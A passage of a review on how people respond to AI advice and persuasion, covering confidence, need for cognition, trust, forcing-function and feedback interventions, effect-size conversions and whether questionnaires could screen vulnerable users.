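Confidence in a particular answer predicted resistance more consistently than any trait did. In all four experiments, people who were more confident before the conversation were less likely to change their answer. Each extra 10 points of confidence (out of 100) reduced the odds of giving in by about 11% in Experiment 1 and by 21% to 24% in the others. Some of this pattern would appear even without persuasion, because people who are guessing often switch answers for no reason.

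What can't be built in is a difference between people who were right and people who were wrong. To look for one, Jones and colleagues pooled first and final conversations in which the truth of the AI's answer didn't depend on its record. Their model gives these rates of persuasion:

| Initial confidence | AI argues for the wrong answer | AI argues for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 83% |
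| 90% | 60% | 77% |

At 50% confidence, people followed right and wrong arguments about equally often. At 90%, they were much harder to talk out of a correct answer but only a little harder to talk out of a mistake. Discernment, measured as d′, rose from about 0.04 to 0.49, and the pattern was slightly stronger when the researchers excluded conversations in which the AI conceded. Higher confidence was therefore associated with better discernment, which nobody has shown for need for cognition in these conversations.

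One possible reason is that people who confidently answer day 9 often know why, and can check the AI's argument against what they know. Someone who confidently answers day 5 may see the mistake as soon as the AI points out that the jar doubles between day 9 and day 10. But confidence was a poor guide to whose initial answer was right, since people who were at least 90% sure were wrong 45% of the time.

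Feeling knowledgeable about a whole subject didn't have the same benefit. Students who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly before the conversations, but the AI persuaded them just as often. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points versus 7.0). But this lead measures how much more persuasive AI was than humans, so it would stay the same if knowledge made people resist both equally.

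Confidence also mattered when people heard objections to their moral judgements. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) asked 56 students and 74 people aged 65 to 83 in Japan about two dilemmas. In one, pulling a switch diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge. Participants gave a judgement, watched a recording of ChatGPT producing arguments against it, and judged again. About a third reversed their judgement in each dilemma.

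In the switch dilemma, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of changing sides by 0.57 (95% interval 0.41 to 0.81). In the footbridge dilemma the estimate was 0.74, but the interval of 0.54 to 1.01 just includes 1 (no effect). People who had found a dilemma difficult were also more likely to change sides. The study had no group that simply answered twice, so it can't rule out that some people might have changed sides anyway. People with little confidence may also have started near the middle of the rating scale, where a single step is enough to count as a reversal.

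Confidence isn't the only thing that matters, because the older participants were more confident than the students but changed sides more often in the switch dilemma (39% compared with 23%). Few of the older participants had used a chatbot before, so age is hard to separate from unfamiliarity with AI.

Tamura and colleagues measured reasoning ability with a full intelligence test, which is rare in this field. In the footbridge dilemma, participants who scored 15 IQ points higher had less than half the odds of changing sides, but IQ didn't clearly predict who changed sides in the switch dilemma. General trust in AI wasn't a clear predictor either, though the sample was too small to rule out a sizeable effect. Neither dilemma has a correct answer, so the more intelligent participants may have resisted because they saw weaknesses in ChatGPT's case or because they were better at defending the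 view they already held.

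## Does prompting people to think help those who least enjoy thinking?

A chatbot's designer can make users pause before they accept its advice, but can't make them enjoy effortful thought more. People low in need for cognition might gain most from the pause, because people who enjoy thinking would have thought about the advice anyway. Or they might gain least, because a pause gives them time to think but doesn't make them want to.

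Meyer and Frederick found that prompts to reflect often failed to help people solve the bat-and-ball problem. But advice from an AI system gives people something specific to check.

### Three ways to interrupt the user

Some hospitals use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to stop doctors from settling on the first diagnosis that comes to mind. Researchers call such interruptions cognitive forcing functions. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested them on people getting advice from an AI system.

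Participants saw photos of meals. In each one they had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and swap it for a low-carbohydrate ingredient with a similar flavour. They chose both from menus of about ten options. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested four replacements, with the carbohydrate saving and flavour similarity of each. On a quarter of the questions it overlooked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing another one. If the meal included rice, for example, a participant could notice that rice was missing from the AI's list.

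The 199 participants were American adults from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person answered two blocks of 12 questions, with a different design in each block. In the two simple designs, the advice and explanation appeared immediately, and one of these designs also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. In the three forcing designs, people had to click a button to see the advice, give their own answer before seeing the advice and then decide whether to change it, or wait 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image. Some people had no AI in one of their blocks.

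The table shows what people did on the questions where the advice was wrong.

| Outcome | No AI | Simple designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose another wrong ingredient | – | 27% | 26% |
| Got both the ingredient and the best replacement right | 18% | 3% | 9% |

The three forcing designs lowered acceptance of the wrong ingredient by 16 percentage points. But people who had no AI still did far better on these questions, and forcing undid less than half of the damage. The designs didn't differ clearly, though with only about 44 people per design, the study could easily have missed a difference.

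Across all questions, forcing made no difference to accuracy. People chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without. Since the advice was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without. So forcing also made people follow good advice less often, but the drop was larger for bad advice. If we count choosing the right ingredient when the AI was right as following the AI, d′ rises from about 0.2 to 0.5 with forcing, a small but real gain in discernment.

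That gain disappears for the complete answer. With forcing, people accepted the AI's whole wrong answer 26% of the time, compared with 30% without it, and its whole right answer about 41% of the time, compared with 46%. d′ stayed at about 0.4. One reason may be that people who rejected the AI's ingredient lost its help with the second choice, because its four replacements were for that ingredient.

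People also rated the forcing designs as more complex than the simple ones (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They trusted the forcing designs slightly less and were slightly less willing to use them often, but those differences could be chance. Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off in which people handled wrong advice best when they trusted and liked the system least. It isn't clear that the designs caused this, since people who trust the system more would follow more wrong advice under any design.

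### Who gained from being interrupted?

After the first block, participants answered four questions on need for cognition, and the researchers split them into two groups at the median score. The next table shows how often each group chose the ingredient the AI had pointed to. The figures for correct advice come from the same calculation as above.

| Group and design | AI right | AI wrong | Difference |
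|---|---|---|---|
| High need for cognition, simple | 85% | 77% | 8 points |
| High need for cognition, forcing | 81% | 57% | 24 points |
| Low need for cognition, simple | 57% | 50% | 7 points |
| Low need for cognition, forcing | 50% | 37% | 13 points |

People who enjoy thinking accepted wrong advice more often than those who enjoy it less, under both kinds of design. The low group accepted less of it more because they got the task wrong in other ways than because they resisted the AI. They also used right advice much less, and when the AI was wrong, they chose an ingredient that was neither its suggestion nor the correct answer about 38% of the time, compared with about 15% in the high group. Counting only accepted mistakes would therefore make disliking thought look protective.

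Some people in the low group may hardly have been trying. The researchers excluded 49 people who chose ingredients that weren't on the plate in more than 55% of questions, but someone who did so in half of them would have been kept. A person who clicks at random and says she dislikes hard thinking will be counted in the low group, and a 30-second wait won't help her. Scores on the trait may therefore partly reflect how carefully people did the task.

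Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing helped people high in need for cognition more than those low in it. On questions with wrong advice, the share of fully correct answers rose significantly in the high group, from 2% to 11%, but not in the low group, where it went from 3% to 6%. Forcing also significantly reduced acceptance of the wrong ingredient in the high group only. Yet the low group's success at finding the right ingredient rose from 9% to 26%, nearly as much as the high group's rise from 8% to 29%.

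A significant gain in one group and a non-significant gain in the other don't show that the gains differ. That requires a test of the interaction, and the paper reports none. A rough version is possible from the published F statistics, because the square root of F is here the size of an effect divided by its standard error. Acceptance of the wrong ingredient fell by 20 points in the high group (F = 8.80) and 13 points in the low group (F = 2.45), so the standard error of the difference between them is

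$$\sqrt{\left(\frac{20}{\sqrt{8.80}}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{13}{\sqrt{2.45}}\right)^2} \approx \sqrt{6.7^2 + 8.3^2} \approx 10.7 \text{ points}$$

The high group's extra benefit was 7 points, with a 95% interval from about −14 to 28. For fully correct answers, it was 6 points, with an interval from about −2 to 14. The results suggest that people who enjoy thinking may have gained more, but they are also compatible with equal gains.

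### Telling people how they use the AI

Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) took a gentler approach in *Designing Against Deskilling*. They gave British adults ten fraction arithmetic problems for practice, then a six-problem test without help. Most participants had a chatbot during practice. It gave hints on request, but gave a complete answer only to people who explicitly asked for one. The researchers call asking for a complete answer "answer offloading".

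Some participants also got metacognitive feedback, which is feedback on how they were managing their own thinking. After each practice problem, they read a short note on how they had used the chatbot, what that meant for their practice, and one thing to notice on the next problem. For example, they might read that the chatbot had done the working, so they had practised reading a solution instead of producing one. The notes never included an instruction to ask for less help. Other participants earned fewer points for a correct answer if they had asked for more help. Some got both the notes and the points scheme, and a control group had no chatbot. The final sample was 704 people, 558 of whom had the chatbot.

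People who had only the chatbot asked for the complete answer on 18% of the problems, compared with 13% for those who also had the notes. Across all the groups with a chatbot, the notes roughly halved the odds of asking for an answer (odds ratio 0.47, interval 0.22 to 1.00) and raised scores on the later test by about 5 percentage points (odds ratio 1.51, interval 0.98 to 2.33). The evidence is moderate because both intervals reach 1 and the results are significant only under the researchers' preregistered one-sided tests, which check only for an effect in the predicted direction.

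The notes seem to have worked by breaking the habit of asking for one answer after another. After asking for one answer, people without the notes asked for the next one 70% of the time, while people with the notes did so 56% of the time. Just under 40% of people asked for an answer at least once, with or without the notes. The points scheme made people use the chatbot less, but it didn't clearly reduce requests for complete answers or improve test scores. In Shaw and Nave's third study, by contrast, money and immediate feedback together made people override more wrong answers.

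Maier and colleagues built the chatbot to give correct answers, so none of this shows whether people can spot bad advice. The notes reduced people's use of complete answers, which helped them learn, but someone who only wanted to get the practice problems right had no reason to ask for fewer.

Each extra point on the five-point need for cognition scale was associated with about half the odds of requesting a complete answer (odds ratio 0.52, interval 0.33 to 0.82) and nearly twice the odds of solving a test problem (1.91). Similarly, in Shaw and Nave's first study, people who enjoy thinking opened the chat less often. But confidence in doing fractions predicted both outcomes more strongly per point (0.32 and 2.39), and the researchers tested the two predictors in separate models. People who are good at fractions need fewer answers and may also enjoy thinking more, so skill may partly explain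 the link between need for cognition and these outcomes.

The benefit of the notes did not clearly depend on the trait. For requests, each extra point of need for cognition multiplied the notes' odds ratio by 0.65, with an interval from 0.26 to 1.62. Suppose the notes have an odds ratio of 0.47 for an average person. For someone one point lower in need for cognition it would then be

$$\frac{0.47}{0.65} \approx 0.72$$

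and the ends of the interval give 0.29 and 1.8. So the notes might have helped people who dislike thinking even more than they helped the average person, or might have led them to ask for more answers. On the later test, the estimate pointed the other way, with people low in need for cognition gaining slightly more from the notes. Maier and colleagues found no evidence that the trait mattered for the benefit, which is fair, but they didn't show that everyone benefits equally.

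### Can both results be right?

The 2021 and 2026 results are compatible, because the intervals are wide enough for the same modest difference to exist in both experiments. Neither result settles whether there is a difference. For requests, the 2026 estimate also suggests a larger benefit for people who enjoy thinking, as the 2021 result did.

There may also be a real difference between the interventions, because forcing leaves the hard part to the user. Someone made to wait 30 seconds still has to look at the plate, work out which food has the most carbohydrates and compare that with the AI's list, and she could just as easily look at her phone. The notes did part of the work by describing people's behaviour to them, so they only had to read a few sentences. If who benefits depends on how much effort is left to the user, forcing should favour people who enjoy effort and the notes should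 not.

Participants also had to do different things in the two experiments. Catching a wrong suggestion takes the ability to find the mistake, while asking for fewer answers takes only restraint, although doing well on the fractions afterwards takes skill too. The 2026 participants were also workers with approval rates of at least 99%, so fewer of them may have been clicking carelessly. If careless people made up much of the group low in need for cognition in 2021, need for cognition would have seemed to matter more in that experiment.

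A direct comparison would measure people's need for cognition, then give them both kinds of intervention on the same task, with some right and some wrong advice. With the 2021 design, it would need roughly 3,600 people instead of 199 to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 7-point difference in how much forcing helps the two groups.

### Asking instead of telling

An AI system can also leave the last step of an argument to the user. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) had 204 people judge whether statements were logically valid. Some got no help, some got the AI's verdict with an explanation, and some got the relevant information phrased as a question. For the Newsmax headline, such a question might be "If a network supports Trump, does it follow that the network plans to expand?"

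People who got questions spotted logically flawed statements better than people who got no help, and better than people who got explanations from an AI system that was always right. The second result is more surprising, because the people who got explanations could have answered everything correctly by copying the AI. Perhaps they didn't trust its verdicts enough, while the questions directed the other group to the exact step that failed.

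This comes closer to training discernment than anything in the fractions experiment, since the task was to judge reasoning. But the gain was on flawed statements, and a question such as "does it follow?" may hint that the answer is no. If the question also made people more suspicious of valid statements, some of the gain would reflect general scepticism rather than better discernment. The gain is also an average over all participants, so it doesn't show whether people who dislike thinking benefited.

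The experiment also did not include an AI system that was wrong. Such a system could mislead people with questions as well as explanations. For example, an AI arguing for day 5 in the sourdough puzzle could ask, "If the jar takes ten days to fill, how full is it after half that time?" Readers who come up with the wrong answer themselves may hold on to it more firmly than readers who are told it, though nobody seems to have tested this. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of design guidance, presents the technique as a way to reduce overreliance, but warns that such measures can backfire and advises designers to test them with their own users.

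### Explaining one's reasons

The simplest prompt is to ask people to explain their judgement, as Littrell, Meyers and Fugelsang did in *Not all bullshit pondered is tossed* (*Applied Cognitive Psychology*). Kara-Yakoubian (2024) describes the paper's three studies in *Explanatory reflection reduces pseudo-profound bullshit receptivity, study finds*. In the first, 136 people rated five pseudo-profound statements and five motivational quotations, wrote down what each one meant and why they had given it that rating, and then rated it again. The second study did the same with 143 people for profound-sounding statements and 138 for scientific ones, some real and some nonsense. The third used true and false news headlines, with 130 people in one experiment and 112 in another.

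After explaining themselves, people found the pseudo-profound statements less profound, but their judgements of scientific nonsense and false headlines didn't change. As Kara-Yakoubian describes the design, everyone wrote explanations, so rating the same sentences twice could have caused the drop. But if a second rating were always lower, ratings of scientific nonsense should have dropped too.

Littrell's explanation is that reflection helps when people already know enough to notice that something is wrong. Anyone who tries to write down what "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty" means will struggle. A lay reader will struggle in the same way with a sentence full of scientific terms, whether or not it is real, and a false headline contains nothing unclear to notice. This fits the earlier distinction between faults that people can find by thinking and facts that they have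 to know.

Kara-Yakoubian reports that acceptance of the nonsense fell but gives no result for the motivational quotations, so it is safer to read this as reduced acceptance than as better discernment. There is no sign of either change for scientific statements or news.

Half of the participants saw the statements attributed to famous or authoritative sources, such as well-known scientists. Littrell told Kara-Yakoubian that even after people had reflected, scientific nonsense and false news from these sources were in some cases nearly as convincing as true statements from an anonymous source. AI explanations often sound like an expert talking about a technical subject, and this kind of reflection had the least effect on statements like that.

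The wording of the prompt may also matter. Someone asked to explain her rating may just build a case for it, like the people who spend their time justifying 10 cents. Littrell suggests asking instead why a claim might be wrong. That is close to actively open-minded thinking, and Dolan (2025), in *A simple cognitive vaccine can make you more resistant to misinformation*, reports an experiment in which a brief message encouraging such thinking helped people tell real news from false. However, no AI system was arguing for the false stories in that experiment.

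## How large are the effects, and do they reflect more than intelligence and trust?

Researchers have reported trait effects as points on a belief scale, as percentages and as odds ratios, so it is hard to tell which trait matters most. It is also unclear how much of each effect is due to the trait itself. People who enjoy thinking may be more intelligent than others or trust AI less, and either could explain why they resist bad AI reasoning.

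### A common scale

When the outcome is a rating, dividing an effect by the spread of the ratings expresses it in standard deviations. When the outcome is yes or no, the usual conversion from an odds ratio (OR) is

$$d = \ln(\text{OR}) \times \frac{\sqrt{3}}{\pi} \approx 0.55 \times \ln(\text{OR})$$

The formula assumes that people follow the AI's answer when their hidden tendency to do so exceeds some threshold. If these tendencies have a logistic distribution, which looks much like a bell curve, their standard deviation is π/√3, or about 1.81, on the log-odds scale. Dividing a log odds ratio by this number gives d, the difference in standard deviations. An odds ratio of 2 gives d = 0.38, and an odds ratio of 0.5 gives d = −0.38.

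The formula can overstate d when the odds ratio comes from a model that compares answers within each person. In Shaw and Nave's first study, people solved 71.0% of the problems when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Those percentages give an odds ratio of 5.3 and a d of 0.92. The researchers' model gives an odds ratio of about 14, which the formula converts to a d of 1.46. The model's odds ratio describes the change for a given person, so it excludes differences in skill between people. With those differences included, the full spread is wider than the 1.81 the formula assumes.

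A study that reports how much people differ allows a correction. Maier and colleagues found that requests for complete answers varied enormously between people, with a standard deviation of 3.85 on the log-odds scale. Their odds ratio for need for cognition was 0.52 per scale point, so the corrected figure is

$$\frac{\ln(0.52)}{\sqrt{1.81^2 + 3.85^2}} \approx \frac{-0.65}{4.25} \approx -0.15$$

The simple formula gives −0.36, more than twice as much.

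### The effects side by side

In the table, a negative number means that people with higher scores went along with the AI less. Effects are per standard deviation of the trait unless otherwise noted in the row.

| Study | Trait | Outcome | Effect (95% interval) | d | Discernment tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danry and colleagues | Cognitive reflection | Extra belief in false headlines after a deceptive instead of an honest explanation | 0.03 points of 5 (about −0.08 to 0.14) | 0.03 | Yes, no clear effect |
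| Danry and colleagues | Trust in AI | Extra belief in false headlines after a false instead of a correct verdict | 0.35 points of 5 (0.25 to 0.45) | 0.31 | Yes, more harm than benefit |
| Shaw and Nave, pooled | Need for cognition | Following a wrong answer instead of overriding it and solving the problem | OR 0.46 (0.33 to 0.64) | −0.43 | No |
| Shaw and Nave, pooled | Fluid intelligence | Same | OR 0.37 (0.26 to 0.51) | −0.55 | No |
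| Shaw and Nave, pooled | Trust in AI | Same | OR 4.36 (2.95 to 6.46) | 0.81 | No |
| Jones and colleagues | Susceptibility to persuasion (whole questionnaire, of which low need for cognition mattered most) | Adopting the AI's answer, right or wrong | 3.9 percentage points (1.2 to 6.6) | About 0.1 | No |
| Maier and colleagues | Need for cognition, per scale point | Asking for a complete answer | OR 0.52 (0.33 to 0.82) | −0.15 | No, the AI was always right |
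| Buçinca and colleagues | Need for cognition, upper against lower half | Extra drop in accepting wrong advice when the design makes people pause | −7 percentage points (about −28 to 14) | −0.2 | Not by trait |
| Lee and colleagues | Cognitive reflection and need for cognition combined | Rated validity of an invented AI prediction | 0.19 points of 7 (−0.01 to 0.37) | – | No |

The estimates for need for cognition are small to moderate, and the largest is for an outcome that also depends on skill at the puzzles. The two estimates for trust are larger than those for the other traits in the same studies. Shaw and Nave's values of d are based on the simple formula and may be too large. For Danry and colleagues, d is the effect divided by 1.13, the spread of ratings that their model did not explain.

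Cognitive reflection appears to be less helpful after AI feedback than without AI. In the pooled headline experiments that Sultan and colleagues analysed, each extra standard deviation of CRT score added 0.33 to d′, which measures in standard deviations how well people tell true headlines from false ones. In Danry and colleagues' study, each extra standard deviation widened the gap between ratings of true and false headlines after AI feedback by about 0.10 points, or 0.09 standard deviations, which is roughly a quarter as much. The comparison is loose because one study used yes-or-no judgements and the other a five-point scale.

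### From odds ratios to people

The same effect in Shaw and Nave's pooled figures can look very different depending on the scale. The odds of a correct answer were 16.07 times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. Multiplying this factor by a trait's odds ratio gives the factor for someone one standard deviation higher on that trait. For need for cognition, the result is 16.07 × 0.83 ≈ 13. The last column shows the accuracy gap in percentage points for someone whose accuracy is as far above 50% when the chatbot is right as it is below 50% when the chatbot is wrong.

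| Person | Factor | d | Gap in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average on all traits | 16 | 1.53 | 60 points (80% against 20%) |
| One standard deviation higher in need for cognition | 13 | 1.43 | 57 points |
| One standard deviation higher in fluid intelligence | 11 | 1.33 | 54 points |
| One standard deviation higher in trust in AI | 45 | 2.10 | 74 points |

This calculation is approximate, because the interval for need for cognition alone allows a factor anywhere from 11 to 16. It also assumes that Shaw and Nave standardised the trait scores. They probably did, since the standard errors for accuracy in Study 1 were almost identical (0.20 or 0.21) across four traits measured on different scales.

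The drop from 16 to 13 closes only 3 of the 60 points on this scale, whereas trust widens the gap by 14 points.

Correlations are just as easy to overrate. If a trait and resistance to bad AI reasoning both follow a bell curve and correlate at r, the share of people above the median on the trait who are also above the median on resistance is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

If the correlation is 0.2, about 56 out of 100 people who enjoy thinking more than most would resist better than most, and 44 would not. A correlation of 0.2 is a reasonable working value for need for cognition. Shaw and Nave's result for following wrong answers corresponds to about 0.4, if we accept the simple conversion, but that outcome also depends on puzzle skill. Jones and colleagues' whole susceptibility questionnaire, in which need for cognition mattered most, gives about 0.1.

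### Why the true effects may be larger

Short tests measure people imprecisely, which makes correlations look weaker than they are. The reliability of a test is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. A true correlation shrinks by the square root of the two reliabilities multiplied together:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{rel}_1 \times \text{rel}_2}$$

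With a true correlation of 0.30 and reliabilities of 0.60 and 0.70, the observed correlation is 0.30 × 0.65, or about 0.19. Researchers would need about 205 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it, instead of the 85 needed for a correlation of 0.30.

Some short scales do better than this. Wolczynski and colleagues measured need for cognition with only three statements, including "I would prefer complex to simple problems", and Cronbach's alpha was 0.88 among 455 people. But alpha shows only how consistent the answers are with one another, and three similar statements can get very consistent answers while missing part of what it means to enjoy thinking.

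The outcome is often measured less reliably than the trait. In Shaw and Nave's first study, each person had seven problems, the chatbot was wrong on about half, and people opened it on about half of those. The average participant therefore had fewer than two chances to reject a wrong answer, too few to measure one person's resistance well. In a model of individual answers, having so few chances mainly widens the interval around a trait's estimated effect, whereas an unreliable trait score shrinks the estimate itself.

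Moderation is even harder to detect. To test whether a warning helps people high in a trait more than people low in it, researchers can estimate the warning's effect in each half of the sample and subtract one estimate from the other. Each half has half the people, so the variance of each estimate doubles, and subtracting adds the two variances. The standard error of the difference is therefore twice that of the overall effect. If the difference is also half as large as the overall effect, its ratio to its standard error is a quarter as large, and the study needs 4², or 16, times as many people to detect the difference as to detect the overall effect.

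Maier and colleagues planned their sample to detect a difference of 0.30 standard deviations between two groups, which takes 139 people per group. By the same standard, detecting that an intervention helps one half of the population 0.15 standard deviations more than the other would take about 4,400 people in total. They did not find that need for cognition changed the benefit of feedback, but their comparison of people with and without feedback had only 558 people, so this is weak evidence against a modest difference. Designs that show everyone both right and wrong answers are more efficient because each person serves as their own comparison.

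### Why the true effects may be smaller

Researchers often test several traits against several outcomes, and some of the links will look important by chance. Shaw and Nave's first study reports tests of four traits against three outcomes. If none of the traits mattered and the 12 tests were independent, there would be a 46% chance of at least one result with p below 0.05.

For need for cognition, the pooled result of 0.83 for the accuracy gap has a p-value of 0.032, which rises to about 0.10 after correcting for the three traits in that analysis. The pooled result of 0.46 for following wrong answers holds up better. Its p-value is about three in a million, so chance is a poor explanation, though puzzle skill could well explain it.

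Focusing on significant results also exaggerates effect sizes. In Jones and colleagues' data, the standard error for the whole susceptibility questionnaire is about 1.4 percentage points, so only an estimate of about 2.7 points or more is significant. If the true difference in persuasion were 2 points, the significant estimates from many repetitions of the study would average about 3.6 points, close to the 3.9 that the researchers found. Need for cognition was also the strongest of ten subscales, and picking the strongest exaggerates its effect in the same way.

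Unreported results are harder to allow for. Danry and colleagues, for example, did not report an estimate for need for cognition. If researchers tend to leave out traits that predict nothing, the average published effect will be too large.

### Testing the traits together

A study has to put need for cognition, intelligence and trust into the same model to show whether need for cognition matters apart from the other two. Danry and colleagues added one trait at a time, as did Maier and colleagues. Shaw and Nave's description of their models suggests they did too.

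Shaw and Nave do report that correlations between their traits in Study 1 lay between −0.19 and 0.18. These seem too small to matter, but intelligence and trust had larger effects than need for cognition did, so even a small overlap could account for part of its effect. If N, F and T stand for need for cognition, fluid intelligence and trust, the log odds ratio for need for cognition tested alone is roughly

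$$m_N \approx b_N + r_{NF}\,b_F + r_{NT}\,b_T$$

Each b is the effect a trait would have in a joint model, and each r is its correlation with need for cognition. In the least favourable case, need for cognition correlates at 0.18 with intelligence and −0.19 with trust, while intelligence and trust are unrelated. Solving the matching equations for all three traits gives these odds ratios for need for cognition:

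| Outcome | Tested alone | Adjusted for intelligence | Adjusted for intelligence and trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a wrong answer instead of overriding it and solving the problem | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy gap between right and wrong AI | 0.83 | 0.88 | 1.09 |

So the protection against following wrong answers would shrink but not disappear, while the narrower accuracy gap could disappear entirely. The real correlations may be closer to zero, and then the original figures would hardly change. Shaw and Nave could settle this by running one more regression.

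Whether to adjust for trust is also debatable. If people who enjoy thinking trust AI less because they have noticed its mistakes, lower trust is part of how the trait protects them, and adjusting for it would hide a real benefit. Intelligence is more clearly an alternative explanation for the trait's apparent effect.

A model that includes both need for cognition and intelligence may still attribute some of the effect of intelligence to need for cognition, because intelligence tests are imperfect. For example, if need for cognition has no effect of its own but correlates at 0.3 with intelligence, which correlates at 0.5 with resistance, then need for cognition will correlate at 0.15 with resistance. Adjusting for a perfect intelligence test would reduce this to zero, but adjusting for a test with a reliability of 0.60 would leave a standardised effect of about 0.06, or two fifths of the original.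 A two-minute test like Shaw and Nave's may well have this problem.

Studies without AI have compared such predictors directly, with mixed results. Trippas and colleagues found that thinking style predicted judgements of syllogisms independently of ability. In Sinayev and Peters' first study, reflection did not help predict other decisions once calculation and numeracy were taken into account. The results seem to depend partly on the task and on how well the study measures ability.

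Knowledge is another possible explanation, and AI studies have mostly measured it by asking people how much they know. Danry and colleagues recommend comparing these self-ratings with an objective test. Without one, researchers can't tell whether reflective people catch a false headline because they think it through or because they already know the story.

### Is trust a better predictor?

Trust has the largest effects in the table, but it doesn't predict every kind of reliance. In Maier and colleagues' study, each extra point of trust in AI multiplied the odds of asking for a complete answer by 1.26, with an interval from 0.86 to 1.84. The task may explain this, since someone who wants to practise fractions can trust the chatbot completely and still prefer to do the work themselves.

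*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) separates asking for advice from relying on it. People with a higher general opinion of the AI's abilities asked for advice more often but did not rely on it more. Reliance correlated with how often people used generative AI outside the study. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, trust predicted both asking for advice and following it, although participants rated their trust only after the task.

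Frequent use could matter because of habit, or because people who find AI useful both use it more and accept more of its advice. Either way, a question about how often someone uses a chatbot might predict reliance just as well as a question about trust, and it measures behaviour rather than an attitude that may shift during the experiment.

### Traits compared with the situation

Shaw and Nave's pooled analysis reports the effects of traits and circumstances in the same units. The next table shows how much a change in each multiplies the accuracy gap and the odds of following a wrong answer instead of overriding it and solving the problem.

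| Change | Accuracy gap | Odds of following a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation more need for cognition | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| One standard deviation more fluid intelligence | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| One standard deviation less trust in AI | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Money and feedback for correct answers | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| No time limit instead of 30 seconds | 1.09 | 0.31 |

By these estimates, money and feedback helped about as much as one standard deviation of fluid intelligence. People given money and feedback overrode the chatbot's wrong answer and solved the problem in 37.1% of cases, about 19 percentage points more often than without them. Under time pressure, people did so in only 6.2% of cases. The estimates for situational factors are much less certain than those for traits. The interval for the effect of money and feedback on following wrong answers runs from 0.15 to 0.93, and their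 effect on the accuracy gap was not significant in the third study.

Feedback, unlike intelligence, is something a designer can give everyone. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, feedback cut a consistently wrong assistant's success from 48% to 21%. This 27-percentage-point drop is as large as the expected difference between people seven standard deviations apart on the whole susceptibility questionnaire, a wider gap than any real sample would contain.

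The quality of the AI's answers matters more than either. Using Shaw and Nave's first study, we estimate that people would solve about 51% of the problems with a chatbot that is right half the time and 67% with one that is right 90% of the time, if they used both in the same way. Each standard deviation of need for cognition raises accuracy by at most about 15 points on problems where the chatbot is wrong. The overall gain is therefore at most about 7 points when the chatbot is wrong half the time, and 1.5 points when it is wrong 10% of the time.

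How well an explanation seems to support its verdict also matters. Danry and colleagues had GPT-4 estimate, from 0 to 1, how likely the public would be to think that a deceptive explanation supported its verdict. For false headlines, a score 0.2 higher went with about 0.25 points more belief on the five-point scale, far more than any plausible effect of cognitive reflection. For true headlines, the coefficients imply almost no relation, although Danry and colleagues interpret the difference between the two kinds of headline as a strong effect on true ones. The analysis compared different explanations for different headlines, so some of the result may reflect how believable the headlines were.

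### Could a test pick out vulnerable users?

An employer might use a short, cheap questionnaire to find staff who need extra training before they use an AI system. Suppose the score correlates at 0.2 with resistance to bad advice, and the employer flags the lowest-scoring fifth of staff. Only about 28% of those flagged would be among the most easily misled fifth, compared with 20% if the employer picked names at random. The questionnaire would therefore miss about 72% of the most easily misled staff, and it would still miss about 62% if the correlation were 0.4.

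An employer also can't tell from most of the published effects whether high scorers would use good advice. Someone who rejects everything the AI suggests could pass the screen and then ignore a correct warning about a drug interaction.

Screening people with a cutoff at the bottom of the CRT scale could also flag far more women than men, because two thirds of the people who scored zero in Frederick's samples were women. Nobody has shown that women are more easily misled by AI, so the screen could discriminate without protecting anyone.

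A more direct test would have people work with the actual system on a set of cases, some of which it gets wrong. This would show whether they reject the bad advice and keep the good, and all participants could get their results as feedback. The test would need many cases per person to give a reliable score, and someone would have to know the right answers.
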